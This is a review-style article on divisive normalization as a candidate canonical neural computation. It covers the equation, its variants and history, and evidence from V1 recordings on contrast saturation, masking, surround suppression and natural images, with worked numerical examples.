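# Divisive normalization as a candidate canonical neural computation

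## The normalization model and the neurons it describes

Divisive normalization is a mathematical model of how neurons respond. It divides the input driving a neuron by a constant plus the summed activity of a large group of neurons. The neuron's firing then depends much more on the strength of its input relative to the activity around it than on the input's absolute strength. Vision scientists developed the model around 1990 to explain the responses of cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Neuroscientists have since fitted much the same equation to smell in fruit flies, to hearing, and to how monkeys' brains represent available rewards. Some of them call divisive normalization a canonical computation, meaning an operation that the nervous system applies in many areas to different problems. The strength of that claim depends on whether these areas share an equation, a function that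 the equation serves, or a biological mechanism.

### Cells in the primary visual cortex

Signals from the eye travel along the optic nerve to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, and from there to the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive them. A V1 neuron responds only to a certain pattern within a certain region of the visual field, which together make up its receptive field. Most V1 neurons fire spikes (the electrical pulses by which neurons signal) at a high rate when a bar or edge is at one particular angle, called the preferred orientation, and at a lower rate as it tilts away from that angle.

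Physiologists often study these cells with gratings, patterns of parallel light and dark stripes whose brightness varies smoothly, like a sine wave. A grating has few properties, so an experimenter can change its angle, stripe width, drift speed or contrast while holding the others fixed. Carandini, Heeger and Movshon (1996), in *Linearity and Gain Control in V1 Simple Cells*, define a grating's contrast as its largest departure from the mean brightness, divided by that mean. A grating at 0% contrast is uniform grey, and at 100% its darkest points are black and its brightest are twice the mean.

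David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel mapped V1 receptive fields in 1962 by flashing bars of light, and sorted the cells into two main kinds. A simple cell has separate ON regions, where it fires when a bright bar appears, and OFF regions, where it fires when the bar goes away. Roughly half of V1 neurons are simple cells. A complex cell also prefers an orientation, but it has no separate ON and OFF regions and keeps responding when the bar shifts a little within the receptive field.

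### The linear model and its failures

The older account of simple cells has two steps. The cell first takes a weighted sum of the light that falls on its receptive field:

L = Σ_i w_i I_i

Here I_i is the light intensity at point i, and w_i is the weight the cell gives that point, positive in ON regions and negative in OFF regions. (The full version also sums over the recent past, with a separate set of weights for each delay.) The model then sets negative sums to zero, because firing rates cannot go below zero and simple cells fire very little at rest. Physiologists call this step rectification. Heeger (1993), in *Modeling Simple-Cell Direction Selectivity With Normalized, Half-Squared, Linear Operators*, then squares the result.

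A weighted sum can explain why a simple cell prefers a particular orientation or direction of motion. If a cell has a vertical ON strip between two OFF strips, a bright vertical bar on the ON strip collects only positive weights, while a horizontal bar crosses all three strips and its contributions cancel. The cell therefore responds more to the vertical bar. If the weights also shift sideways with increasing delay, the cell will prefer one direction of motion. Heeger cites a test by McLean and Palmer, who measured the weights of individual simple cells in 1989 and, for most cells, could use them to predict which way a bar had to move to excite the cell.

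The linear sum is also attractive because it has a property called superposition, which means that the response to two patterns shown together equals the sum of the responses to each alone. If a real cell had this property, an experimenter could light up each pixel of a screen in turn, record the cell's responses, and use them to predict its response to any image.

*Normalization by orientation-tuned surround in human V1-V3* (Fang, Bloem and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the standard "energy" model, in which a complex cell squares the outputs of two linear filters and adds them. The filters have the same orientation and stripe width but are offset by a quarter of a cycle, so as a grating drifts past, one output follows a sine and the other a cosine. Since sin² + cos² = 1, the sum stays the same wherever the stripes are.

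Superposition fails in real cells, and it fails in several ways:

- Doubling the contrast of a grating should double the response. At high contrasts the response barely grows, an effect called contrast saturation.
- A grating at right angles to the preferred orientation does nothing when shown alone, yet it weakens the response to a preferred grating when laid over it (cross-orientation suppression). A pattern placed around the receptive field can do the same (surround suppression).
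- Responses arrive earlier as contrast rises, whereas scaling the input of a linear system changes only the size of its output.
- Responses to flickering gratings give the wrong predictions for drifting ones.

Carandini and colleagues show a cell whose responses level off as contrast rises, even for gratings of the wrong stripe width, which evoke few spikes. The saturation follows the contrast of the stimulus rather than the cell's own firing, so a limit on how fast the cell can fire probably doesn't explain it. Something other than the cell's own output seems to be reducing its gain, the factor by which its response scales with its input.

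### The equation

The normalization model keeps the linear sum and adds a division:

R_j = γ D_j^n / (σ^n + Σ_k D_k^n)

R_j is the response of neuron j, and D_j is its drive, meaning its input before division. For a simple cell, the drive is the weighted sum L after rectification. The sum Σ_k D_k^n runs over the normalization pool, the neurons whose activity goes into the denominator. Heeger includes neuron j in its own pool, so each cell helps to suppress itself. The exponent n boosts strong drives more than weak ones. Fits to V1 neurons generally put it between 1 and 3.5, with an average of about 2. The constant γ sets the overall scale of the responses. The semi-saturation constant σ prevents division by zero when the screen is blank and sets how strong the input must be before responses begin to level off.

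The equation has two regimes. When the pool's activity is small compared with σ^n, the denominator hardly changes, and the response is close to γ D_j^n / σ^n. When the pool's activity is large, σ hardly matters, and the response is close to γ D_j^n / Σ_k D_k^n, which is γ times the neuron's share of the pool's total. The crossover is where the pool's sum equals σ^n and the population's total response is half its maximum, which is why σ is called the semi-saturation constant.

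When all the neurons share one pool and together make it up, their responses add up to γ S / (σ^n + S), where S is the pool's sum. This total rises towards γ as S grows but never reaches it. The ratio of neuron i's response to neuron j's is (D_i / D_j)^n, because the denominators cancel. Strengthening a stimulus scales every drive by the same factor, so it leaves the relative responses unchanged.

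If three neurons have drives of 10, 20 and 40, with n = 1, σ = 10 and γ = 100, the drives in the pool sum to 70. The denominator is therefore 80, and the responses are 12.5, 25 and 50. The table shows three changes to this starting point.

| Case | Drives | Denominator | Responses | Total response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10, 20, 40 | 80 | 12.5, 25, 50 | 87.5 |
| Every drive doubled | 20, 40, 80 | 150 | 13.3, 26.7, 53.3 | 93.3 |
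| Only the largest drive tripled | 10, 20, 120 | 160 | 6.25, 12.5, 75 | 93.75 |
| Starting drives, n = 2 | 10, 20, 40 | 2,200 | 4.5, 18.2, 72.7 | 95.5 |

Doubling every drive raises the total response by less than 7%, and the responses stay in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. The responses saturate even though no neuron has reached its own limit. Tripling only the largest drive halves the responses of the other two neurons, although their own inputs have not changed. A linear model with a threshold cannot produce this suppression. With n = 2, the ratios widen to 1 : 4 : 16, and the neuron with the strongest drive produces most of the total response.

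How much the response saturates depends on the initial drives. With n back at 1 and drives of only 1, 2 and 4, the total response is about 41, and doubling the drives raises it to about 58, an increase of about 40%. The neurons respond more linearly in this range because the pool is still small relative to σ.

The name "normalization" comes from an analogy with vectors. Normalizing a vector means dividing each component by the vector's length, which keeps its direction and discards its size. With n = 2, the denominator contains the squared length of the vector of drives. Carandini and colleagues describe normalization slightly differently, saying that the model rescales the gain of every cell in the pool by the same amount.

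### What the pool measures

In a model of V1, the normalization pool needs to be broad. Heeger's 1993 simulation had 240 model cells, covering four orientations, five stripe widths, three motion preferences and four positions of the stripes within the receptive field. Cells that differed only in orientation shared the same divisor. When the weights are chosen to cover the range evenly, the sum of the squared drives is proportional to the energy of the stimulus within that range, whatever its orientation.

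Energy is close to contrast but not identical to it, and Heeger used the difference to explain why some linear predictions failed. A drifting grating of contrast c has energy c². A flickering grating, whose stripes stay in place while light and dark swap, is mathematically the sum of two gratings that drift in opposite directions, each with contrast c/2. Its energy is (c/2)² + (c/2)² = c²/2, half as much. So at equal contrast, the pool divides the response by less when the grating flickers than when it drifts. Physiologists had assumed linearity and used responses to flickering gratings to predict responses to drifting ones, and their predictions for the nonpreferred direction were too high. Heeger's model produces the same kind of error, even though the linear weights still determine the cell's preference for a direction. Much of the model's appeal is that the linear stage accounts for what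 a cell prefers and the later stages account for its departures from linearity.

### Variants

Researchers have changed nearly every part of the equation to suit one system or another. A general form that gathers most of the changes is

R_j = γ ((Σ_k w_jk I_k)^n + β) / (σ^n + (Σ_k α_jk I_k^m)^p)

In the numerator, the drive is now written as a weighted sum of inputs I_k. The baseline term β represents activity that is present without any stimulus. Because β is in the numerator, the pool can suppress a neuron's resting activity as well as its response. The exponents n, m and p may differ, so the pool can grow faster or slower with the stimulus than the drive does.

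The weights α_jk matter most for the argument about what recurs. They let some members of the pool count for more than others. For example, a V1 neuron's pool usually gives more weight to neurons that respond to nearby parts of the visual field. Early versions left orientation out of the weighting, which is called untuned normalization. Lee and Maunsell (2009), in *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, explain that because the pool contains cells of all preferences, any grating will excite a comparable number of them, so the strength of the division depends only on contrast. In tuned normalization, neurons with preferences similar to neuron j's weigh more heavily in its pool. Each neuron then has its own denominator, so the denominators no longer cancel when one compares two neurons, and the result about constant ratios holds only approximately, or not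 at all.

The basic equation also leaves out time. Heeger built his model as a feedback network, in which the cells' responses control their own gain, and the equation describes the responses the network settles into under a steady drifting grating. To keep the network from oscillating, he had to average the feedback signal over time. Division therefore lags behind the stimulus, so the model cells fire a burst at stimulus onset, which lasts longer at low contrast than at high contrast. Real simple cells also begin with a burst. Averaging over longer periods turns the same equation into a model of adaptation, in which recent light or contrast sets the present sensitivity.

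The normalization model can be formulated in so many ways that it is hard to say what it predicts. Partly for this reason, Sawada and Petrov (2017) proposed a standard formulation in *The divisive normalization model of V1 neurons*. They describe the model's core as linear filtering, rectification and division.

### Where the model came from

The idea of dividing by a pool is older than its use in V1. In 1966 Naka and Rushton recorded from fish retinas and described responses that rise with light intensity and level off, following the curve that the normalization equation gives for a pool of one. In 1983 Werner Reichardt and his colleagues used division by pooled activity to explain why certain motion responses in flies depend so little on the size of the moving object. Stephen Grossberg had been studying networks of mutually inhibiting cells with similar properties, mostly in theory. Carandini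 and colleagues call their model's resemblance to his work surprising, and see the same resemblance in David Marr's 1970 theory of the neocortex.

The physiologist John Robson first proposed normalization for V1 in two conference talks in 1988. Physiologists already knew about saturation and cross-orientation suppression. The vision scientist Norma Graham, on her research page *Normalization*, credits Robson, and later Heeger, with seeing that one process could produce both by keeping the total response of a set of neurons at or below a ceiling. Duane Albrecht and Wilson Geisler published a model of this kind for simple cells in 1991.

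Most later work cites Heeger (1992), *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex* ("striate cortex" is another name for V1). Heeger started from the linear and energy models and let the cells inhibit one another, so that their responses became relative to the contrast of the stimulus. He reported no new recordings, but he reviewed measurements that others had published and showed that his model accounted for many more of them than its predecessor did. This supports the model, though less strongly than predicting results in advance would have, since he knew the phenomena when he built it. *Linearity and Normalization in Simple Cells of the Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* (Carandini, Heeger and Movshon, 1997) then tested the model quantitatively on new data from monkey neurons.

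### The claim that the computation is canonical

In 2012, twenty years after the first paper, Matteo Carandini and David Heeger reviewed evidence from several senses and species and proposed that normalization is a canonical neural computation. They defined canonical computations as "standard computational modules that apply the same fundamental operations in a variety of contexts" and compared them to modules that engineers copy and chain together, such as transistors. Their already established examples were linear filtering, which is the weighted sum in the older V1 model, and exponentiation, which acts as a soft threshold. They made the claim about normalization for sensory systems and said it "possibly" extends to other systems.

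They also distinguished it from the older claim that the cortex repeats a canonical microcircuit, a standard pattern of wiring. A canonical computation in their sense can use different circuits and components in different brain areas or species. They looked to the uses of division to explain why normalization turns up so often. They rejected a common circuit as the explanation because the circuits already known were not all alike. The recent paper *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* keeps to this view. It treats the model as a description of a computation that various mechanisms could carry out, and counts working memory and decision-making among the model's applications.

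Because this definition allows any circuit, finding an unexpected mechanism in some brain area cannot count against the claim, which rests almost entirely on how well the equation fits. But the general form of the equation has free exponents, adjustable weights and a baseline, so it can fit many curves that rise and level off. Carandini and Heeger themselves advised using as few parameters as possible. A good fit to a single saturating curve is therefore weak evidence that a brain area normalizes. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that vary the drive and the pool separately, and from comparisons in which a rival model had a fair chance of fitting the data better.

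## Recordings with gratings: saturation, masking and surround suppression

Gratings let an experimenter change the drive to a V1 neuron while keeping the activity of its normalization pool almost constant, or the reverse. Tilting a grating away from the neuron's preferred orientation weakens the drive, but the pool stays about as active because it contains cells tuned to every orientation. Adding a second grating that the neuron does not respond to makes the pool more active without changing the drive. Heeger knew of many results of both kinds when he built the model, but his equation has to account for them with the same few constants, and recordings from a single cell could show that it fails to.

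### Contrast saturation

When a single grating of contrast c covers the receptive field, the drive and the pool's activity both grow with c, and the normalization equation becomes

R = γ (Lc)^n / (σ^n + c^n)

Here L measures how well the grating matches the neuron's linear receptive field, and is 1 for the preferred grating and smaller for any other. The semi-saturation constant σ is now a contrast. With n = 2, σ = 20% and γ = 100 spikes per second, preferred gratings of 10, 20, 40 and 80% contrast evoke 20, 50, 80 and 94 spikes per second. Doubling the contrast from 10 to 20% multiplies the response by 2.5, because at low contrast the squaring matters more than the division, while doubling it from 40 to 80% raises the response by only 18%.

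Any process that flattens a neuron's output as its own drive rises (a compressive nonlinearity) could give the same four numbers. For the preferred grating, the compressive curve R = 100 D² / (20² + D²), where D = Lc is the neuron's own drive, matches the normalization model exactly. The two models predict different responses when the grating is poorly oriented. If a tilt halves L, the numerator in the normalization model falls to a quarter and the denominator stays the same, so the response also falls to a quarter. In the compressive model, the neuron responds as if the contrast had been halved.

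| Contrast | Preferred grating, both models | Tilted grating, normalization | Tilted grating, compressive nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| 20% | 50 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 40% | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| 80% | 94 | 23.5 | 80 |

With normalization, the response to the tilted grating saturates at the same contrast as the response to the preferred grating, but at a quarter of the firing rate. The compressive model's response to the tilted grating keeps rising with contrast, and by 80% contrast it is almost equal to the response to the preferred grating.

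Real simple cells mostly follow the normalization pattern. Carandini, Heeger and Movshon (1999) plot one cell's responses to gratings of three stripe widths on a logarithmic scale. The three contrast curves are vertically shifted copies of one another, so the ratios between the responses stay constant even as all three curves level off. Varying the orientation gives much the same result. Several laboratories had reported by the 1980s that changing the contrast rescales a cell's tuning curve without changing its shape. This would also be true of a linear cell, except that its responses would not saturate.

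These curves confirm that the neuron's own firing limit is not the main cause, but saturation earlier in the pathway is harder to rule out. If signals from the lateral geniculate nucleus already level off with contrast, the V1 neuron receives L multiplied by some saturating function of c, and the ratio between responses to preferred and tilted gratings again stays constant. Geniculate cells in cats do lower their gain at high contrast, as do M cells, one class of geniculate cell in monkeys. Carandini and colleagues concede that their model attributes to the cortex an effect that begins partly at earlier stages. The tilted-grating test therefore supports a gain that depends on the stimulus, but doesn't establish where in the visual pathway the gain changes.

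Later experiments in cats, monkeys and mice, however, found that tuning for stripe width depends somewhat on contrast. Some cells also "supersaturate", meaning that their response falls at the highest contrasts. Camillo, Ahmadlou and Heimel (2020), in *Contrast-Dependence of Temporal Frequency Tuning in Mouse V1*, saw this occasionally in anaesthetized mice. The basic equation cannot produce supersaturation, since c^n / (σ^n + c^n) always rises with c. The general form can, if the pool's exponent is larger than the drive's, but this adds a free parameter.

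### Cross-orientation suppression

In a masking experiment, the experimenter lays two gratings over each other to form a plaid. One of them, the test, has the neuron's preferred orientation. The other, the mask, often lies at right angles to it and evokes no spikes alone. The mask then adds nothing to the numerator, but it excites other members of the pool:

R = γ c_t^n / (σ^n + c_t^n + c_m^n)

Here c_t and c_m are the contrasts of the test and mask. With the same constants as before, a 40% mask cuts the response to a 20% test from 50 spikes per second to about 17, but cuts the response to an 80% test only from 94 to about 76. The mask has the same effect as raising the semi-saturation constant to √(20² + 40²), or about 45%, so the neuron needs 2.2 times as much test contrast to reach any given response. On a logarithmic contrast axis, the curve moves to the right without changing shape.

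If the mask instead subtracted a fixed number of spikes, the amount that reduces a response of 50 to 17 would reduce 94 to 61. It would also eliminate the response to a 10% test, for which the normalization equation still gives about 5. The compressive nonlinearity predicts no suppression, because it depends only on the neuron's own drive, which the mask does not change.

Carandini and colleagues show a simple cell whose responses roughly fit the equation. Under a 50% mask, the cell responded only when the test had high contrast, and across five test contrasts and three mask contrasts its response curves shifted to the right. Other laboratories, however, had reported that masks shift the curve downwards on a logarithmic response scale. Carandini and colleagues suggest that the mask in those cases may have excited the cell slightly, perhaps too weakly to produce spikes, and so contributed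 to the numerator as well. This is consistent with the normalization equation, but the explanation came after the fact, and testing it would require measuring the mask's effect below the spiking threshold.

In masking experiments, suppression hardly depends on the mask's direction of motion, depends little on its orientation, and changes only gradually with its stripe width and speed. This is consistent with a pool of neurons that have many different preferences. A mask shown to one eye can also suppress the response to a test grating shown to the other, although suppression is usually stronger when both gratings reach the same eye.

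A drifting mask suppresses the cell steadily, even though its stripes keep moving through the receptive field. When the mask's contrast instead varies as c cos(ωt), the suppression rises and falls twice per cycle. Both results follow if the pool measures energy. The energy of a drifting grating is constant, while that of the second mask is c² cos²(ωt) = c² (1 + cos 2ωt) / 2, which oscillates at twice the frequency of the contrast. Complex cells or a large group of simple cells could supply this energy signal, but a single simple cell could not.

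Most of this early work used anaesthetized animals. Das and Ray (2021), in *Effect of Cross-Orientation Normalization on Different Neural Measures*, recorded from V1 in two awake monkeys trained to keep their eyes on a small dot. They paired two orthogonal gratings, each at 0, 6.2, 12.5, 25 or 50% contrast, in all 25 combinations. They counted spikes without sorting them by neuron, so each of their 50 electrodes probably recorded several cells. At one example electrode, a grating that evoked almost no response at any contrast weakened the response to the preferred grating when the two appeared together, including the burst of spikes at stimulus onset. This limits how slowly the pool can act, because the onset burst in Heeger's model comes from the delay before division takes full effect.

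Das and Ray also measured three signals that reflect the combined electrical activity of many cells around the electrode: gamma power (32–80 Hz), high-gamma power (104–248 Hz) and the response that follows a flickering stimulus. Normalization was weakest in spikes and progressively stronger in high gamma, the flicker response and gamma. One equation could describe all four measures, but only with different values of σ and of α, a weight that controls how strongly each orientation suppresses cells that prefer the other. Comparing normalization strength between two brain areas therefore means little unless the experimenters recorded the same kind of signal in both.

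Normalization strength also varies between cells. Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean (2023), in *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex*, imaged and recorded V1 neurons in awake mice and found a range of strengths similar to those in cats and macaques. Carandini, Movshon and Ferster (1998) found a few macaque cells whose response to the preferred grating grew when they added an orthogonal one. Prolonged viewing of plaids made some of these cells show suppression instead, so the constants fitted to a cell partly reflect what the animal has recently seen.

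### Stimuli that excite alone and suppress in company

The masks so far evoked nothing alone. The equation makes a less obvious prediction for a second grating that excites the neuron weakly. Setting n = 1 keeps the algebra short:

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂) / (σ + c₁ + c₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the highest responses that the two gratings could each evoke alone if contrast were unlimited. Raising c₂ increases both the numerator and the denominator. Differentiating with respect to c₂ shows that the response rises if w₂ is greater than w₁c₁ / (σ + c₁), which is the neuron's response to the first grating alone, and falls if w₂ is smaller. Adding a weak stimulus can therefore increase the response of a neuron that is firing slowly, but reduces it if the neuron is already firing faster than that stimulus could ever drive it alone.

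Suppose that w₁ = 100, w₂ = 25 and σ = 20%. The second grating, alone at 40% contrast, evokes about 17 spikes per second. Adding it to the first grating raises the response from 20 to 23 when the first grating has 5% contrast, but lowers it from 67 to 50 when the first has 40% contrast. The effect changes from raising to lowering the response at a first-grating contrast of about 6.7%, where the first grating alone evokes exactly 25 spikes per second and adding the second at any contrast has no effect.

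Carandini and colleagues recorded this reversal in a simple cell that responded weakly to the mask alone. Raising the mask's contrast increased the response in some combinations and reduced it in others, and the fitted model reproduced both changes. In simple cells, the two gratings' contributions rise and fall as the stripes drift. They can peak together or partly cancel, so the crossover also depends on their relative timing.

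This is a more demanding test than masking with a silent grating. Here the same stimulus can excite or inhibit a cell, depending on what else is on the screen, so a fixed division into excitatory and inhibitory stimuli cannot explain the result, though it could explain ordinary masking. A compressive nonlinearity cannot explain the inhibition either, because if the second grating adds to the drive, it can only raise the response or leave it unchanged.

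The same equation explains why V1 neurons often respond to two stimuli with roughly the average of their separate responses, as Zayyad and colleagues describe. When both gratings have the same contrast, well above σ, the expression approaches (w₁ + w₂) / 2. At low contrast it approaches (w₁ + w₂)c / σ, the sum of the separate responses.

### The macaque recordings of 1997

*Linearity and Normalization in Simple Cells of the Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* tested these relations together in individual cells. Carandini and colleagues recorded simple cells in paralysed, anaesthetized macaques. The stimuli were drifting gratings of many contrasts, orientations, stripe widths and speeds; plaids of two gratings; and gratings masked by flickering visual noise.

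Because the model's cells control one another's gain, predicting their responses generally requires a computer simulation. Carandini and colleagues managed to solve the model for drifting gratings and plaids, and they say plainly that they designed it so that they could. For a single grating, the size of the response is proportional to

[Lc / √(σ(f)² + c²)]^n

where f is the rate at which the stripes pass a point on the screen, in cycles per second (Hz). The exponent now acts after the division, but when n = 2 the expression is the same as the one used above for saturation. For a plaid, the numerator holds the combined drive of the two gratings, and c² in the denominator becomes c₁² + c₂². A second pair of equations gives the timing of the responses.

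They then fitted these equations to each cell's responses to a whole set of stimuli at once. This is a demanding test because the same constants must account for saturation, masking and tuning together, whereas a separate curve for every mask or orientation could have fitted almost any result. Carandini and colleagues report good fits to both the linear and the nonlinear behaviour of the cells.

They also tested an alternative model on the same task, in which a compressive nonlinearity follows the linear stage, and it did considerably worse. The results with tilted gratings and silent masks explain why. The alternative's poor performance is strong evidence that something besides a cell's own drive sets its gain. It is much weaker evidence for this particular form of division, because they did not test a model in which cells suppress each other by some other rule.

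Contrast also affects the timing of responses. In cat V1, responses to gratings that drift at 2 Hz arrive on average around 47 milliseconds earlier at high contrast, compared with less than 20 milliseconds earlier in the geniculate nucleus at 2 to 5 Hz. High contrast also lets cells follow faster stimuli. In monkey V1, the highest frequency that cells respond to rises from around 10 Hz at low contrast to around 30 Hz at 64% contrast, while geniculate cells hardly change. Unlike an equation for firing rates alone, the 1997 model accounts for both effects, because it includes the electrical properties of the cell membrane.

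The membrane's conductance g measures how easily charge leaks through it, and its capacitance C measures how much charge it stores per unit of voltage. For a steady input, the gain is 1/g, and the voltage settles in a time proportional to C/g. The model assumes that the pool raises g, which makes the response both smaller and faster.

The dependence on frequency follows from the same assumption. A leaky membrane's response to an input oscillating at frequency f is proportional to 1/√(g² + (2πfC)²). If g² grows as a constant plus the squared contrast, the constant and the frequency term combine into σ(f)², which gives the denominator above. If σ(f) is 10% for a slow grating and 30% for a fast one, with n = 2, the slow grating evokes five times the response of the fast one at 10% contrast, but only about 12% more at 80% contrast.

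To fit the data, the cells' time constants, which were between 10 and 100 milliseconds for a blank screen, had to fall about fourfold at full contrast, so the conductance had to rise fourfold. Some plaids and noise masks required even larger increases. Carandini and colleagues consider such increases probably unrealistic, and attribute part of the excess to treating the geniculate nucleus as perfectly linear. They also chose the exact relation between pool activity and conductance for mathematical convenience. A good fit to spike timing therefore does not establish the proposed mechanism.

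Results from mice partly support the timing predictions. Camillo and colleagues recorded 59 units (probably single neurons, judging by spike shape) in four animals, using five contrasts and drift rates from 0.5 to 16 Hz. The median preferred frequency rose from 1.2 Hz at 10% contrast to 2.9 Hz at 90%, in the same direction as in monkeys. Units also needed a higher contrast at 8 Hz than at 0.5 Hz to reach half their response to a full-contrast grating, as expected if σ grows with frequency. A normalization equation with a single σ and a single exponent approximately matched the population's responses, but it missed the change in tuning at low and intermediate frequencies. A saturating curve fitted separately at each frequency typically explained 98% of the variance in a unit's responses. Refitting the constants for each condition can therefore hide a model's failure to explain changes between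 conditions.

### Competition between two gratings across a population

Seeing how the cortex represents a plaid requires recordings from many neurons with different preferences. Busse, Wade and Carandini (2009), in *Representation of Concurrent Stimuli by Population Activity in Visual Cortex*, implanted a grid of 100 electrodes covering 16 square millimetres in the V1 of anaesthetized cats. They plotted the response at each recording site against the site's preferred orientation. A single grating produced a bell-shaped curve of activity that peaked at the sites preferring the grating's orientation.

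Raising the contrast made the hill taller but not wider. A model that multiplied one fixed hill by one saturating function of contrast explained, on average, 98.5% of the variance across nine data sets. The behaviour of single neurons does not guarantee this constant width. The hill would narrow as contrast rose if sharply tuned neurons tended to need more contrast, but Busse and colleagues found no relation between tuning width and semi-saturation contrast in 75 individual neurons.

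The exponent was about 2.2 for the typical neuron but only 1.0 for the population, because neurons have widely different semi-saturation contrasts, and averaging steep curves that rise at different contrasts gives a shallow one. An exponent fitted to a signal pooled over many cells, such as a brain scan, may therefore be a poor estimate of the exponent in individual cells.

The population's response to two gratings depended on their relative contrast. When both had 12% contrast, the activity had two hills. When one had 50% and the other 12%, the hill for the weaker grating almost disappeared, although that grating evoked a large response alone. To measure this effect, Busse and colleagues described the response to each plaid as a weighted sum of the responses to its two gratings. A weight of 1 means that a grating contributes as much as it would alone.

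The normalization model predicts these weights. Its equation for the population is

R = γ (c₁^n G₁ + c₂^n G₂) / (σ^n + c_rms^n), with c_rms = √(c₁² + c₂²)

G₁ and G₂ are the bell-shaped hills for the two orientations. Dividing a grating's contribution within the plaid by its response alone gives its weight:

weight of grating 1 = (σ^n + c₁^n) / (σ^n + c_rms^n)

The weight is always less than 1 when a second grating is present. It stays close to 1 for a grating much stronger than the other and becomes small for one much weaker. The table compares the weights Busse and colleagues measured in one experiment with those the formula gives for n = 2 and σ = 20%, the values from the earlier examples.

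| Contrasts in the plaid | Measured weights | Weights from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 12% and 12% | 0.77 and 0.77 | 0.79 and 0.79 |
| 12% and 6% | 0.99 and 0.24 | 0.94 and 0.75 |
| 50% and 12% | 0.92 and 0.02 | 0.95 and 0.18 |

The formula gives the right order, even with constants not fitted to these data, but the weaker grating was suppressed more in the cat than the formula predicts. A 6% grating evokes little activity alone, so its weight is hard to measure precisely, and one experiment is not enough to tell whether the discrepancy is real. Busse and colleagues, who fitted the constants, report that one normalization model accounts for the full range of behaviour. The model also predicted electrical signals that they traced to V1 in humans.

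They also tested two simpler rules. Giving both gratings equal weight produced a fit quality of about 94% when the contrasts were similar, but 82% when they were not. Ignoring the weaker grating gave the reverse pattern, about 73% for similar contrasts and 92% for the rest. An experimenter who tested only one range of contrasts could therefore conclude that V1 adds its inputs, or that it responds only to the stronger one. Normalization produces both behaviors from one equation, without a separate mechanism to choose between them.

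"Winner-take-all" is a slight overstatement, because the equation never sets a weight to zero. With the constants in the table, a 12% grating evokes 26 spikes per second alone and about 5 when a 50% grating is also present. Those 5 spikes might still carry information to later areas, but the population's activity would mostly reflect the stronger grating.

### Surround suppression

The third phenomenon is surround suppression. When physiologists gradually widen a circular window containing a grating, the response grows until the grating fills the receptive field. In many V1 neurons, it then falls as the grating spreads further. A ring-shaped grating outside the receptive field evokes no spikes, but it can weaken the response to a disc in the centre. Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon (2002) used drifting gratings to study these influences in macaques in *Nature and interaction of signals from the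 receptive field center and surround*. They note that these inhibitory surrounds make V1 neurons combine information over a larger part of the visual field than physiologists once thought.

Normalization can produce surround suppression if the pool covers more of the visual field than the receptive field does:

R = γ c_c^n / (σ^n + c_c^n + k c_s^n)

Here c_c and c_s are the contrasts in the centre and surround, and k is the weight of the surround in the pool. With k = 1 and the earlier constants, a 40% contrast grating evokes 80 spikes per second when it fills only the receptive field, and 44 when it also covers the surround. At 10% contrast, covering the surround lowers the response only from 20 to 17. The surround therefore reduces the response by 44% at the higher contrast and 17% at the lower, so a neuron should respond well to larger gratings when contrast is low.

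A larger grating should also increase saturation, because it activates more of the pool. In recordings from the lateral geniculate nucleus, responses do saturate with contrast when the grating fills a large window but not when it fills a small one. The large gratings evoke fewer spikes, so, as with the tilted gratings, a limit on the neuron's own firing rate cannot explain the saturation.

With k = 1, the surround equation has the same form as the masking equation, so a ring around the receptive field and an orthogonal grating on top of it, both at 40% contrast, would reduce the response by the same amount. Carandini and colleagues were still reluctant in 1999 to treat the two effects as one. They describe their model as local in space, say that they did not design it for surround suppression, and question whether the surround's effect is divisive at all. They cite evidence from cats that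 divisive gain control comes from a restricted region of space, which would make the pool responsible for masking too small to explain the surround's effect.

Orientation gives another reason for caution, because masks suppress responses at almost any orientation, while the surround may be more selective. Fang and colleagues proposed a surround pool tuned to orientation after finding that the standard model failed to predict human brain responses to curved patterns. If they are right, surround suppression is a form of tuned normalization, and masking within the receptive field is untuned. The general equation can describe both, since its weights can depend on position and orientation together. But each additional pool adds weights to fit, and success with masks is then weak evidence that the surround will follow the same rule.

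Several laboratories have found V1 neurons that fire more when particular patterns appear outside the receptive field. The equation above can't produce this effect, because the surround appears only in the denominator and k is positive. To account for these cells, the surround would have to add to the drive or reduce activity in part of the pool, and either change would go beyond dividing a neuron's drive by the activity around it.

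## Tests on natural images and complex patterns

Unlike a grating, a photograph of a street contains many orientations, stripe widths and contrasts, which vary across the image. If the normalization model describes what V1 does in ordinary vision, constants fitted to simple patterns should also predict responses to pictures that weren't used in the fitting. Physiologists disagree about how well V1 models generalize from simple patterns to natural images. Fang and colleagues cite several studies in which models fitted to artificial patterns did poorly on natural images, and one that defends the use of artificial patterns.

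In *A Two-Stage Cascade Model of BOLD Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, Kay, Winawer and colleagues (2013) directly tested whether a model fitted to controlled patterns could predict responses to pictures of 35 objects. They used functional MRI, which tracks the combined activity of the many neurons in each small volume of brain by measuring changes in blood oxygen. In V1, the model accounted for 65% of the explainable variance, the variation in responses caused by the pictures rather than by random noise, and it did better on the controlled patterns. The model includes a normalization stage but is also sensitive to how contrast varies from place to place, so the 65% does not show how much the division contributed.

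### Fixed parameters and falsifiable predictions

The general equation has free exponents, weights and a baseline, so another worry is that the model may be flexible enough to fit any result. In response, Sawada and Petrov first implemented their standard formulation in software. Their program takes a still greyscale image and returns a firing rate, so the same model can run on the stimuli of any experiment without a new derivation for each. They reviewed 30 phenomena that physiologists had reported in V1 and simulated dozens of the key experiments with a standard set of parameters, chosen to be consistent with physiological measurements. The simulations reproduced the results qualitatively, meaning that the curves had the right shape even where the numbers differed. Covering so much with one set of parameters is impressive. However, the phenomena were already known, a qualitative match is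 easier to achieve than a quantitative one, and a model of still images cannot address the effects of contrast on timing.

Proponents answer the criticism that the model is too flexible by arguing that its parameters may differ between neurons, because neurons differ, but must stay fixed for any one neuron. Measuring a neuron's contrast curve determines γ, σ and n. With an untuned pool, these values also determine how much a mask that evokes no response by itself will weaken the neuron's response, so they cannot be adjusted afterward to fix a wrong prediction. The model is therefore easiest to refute by testing a single cell with many different stimuli.

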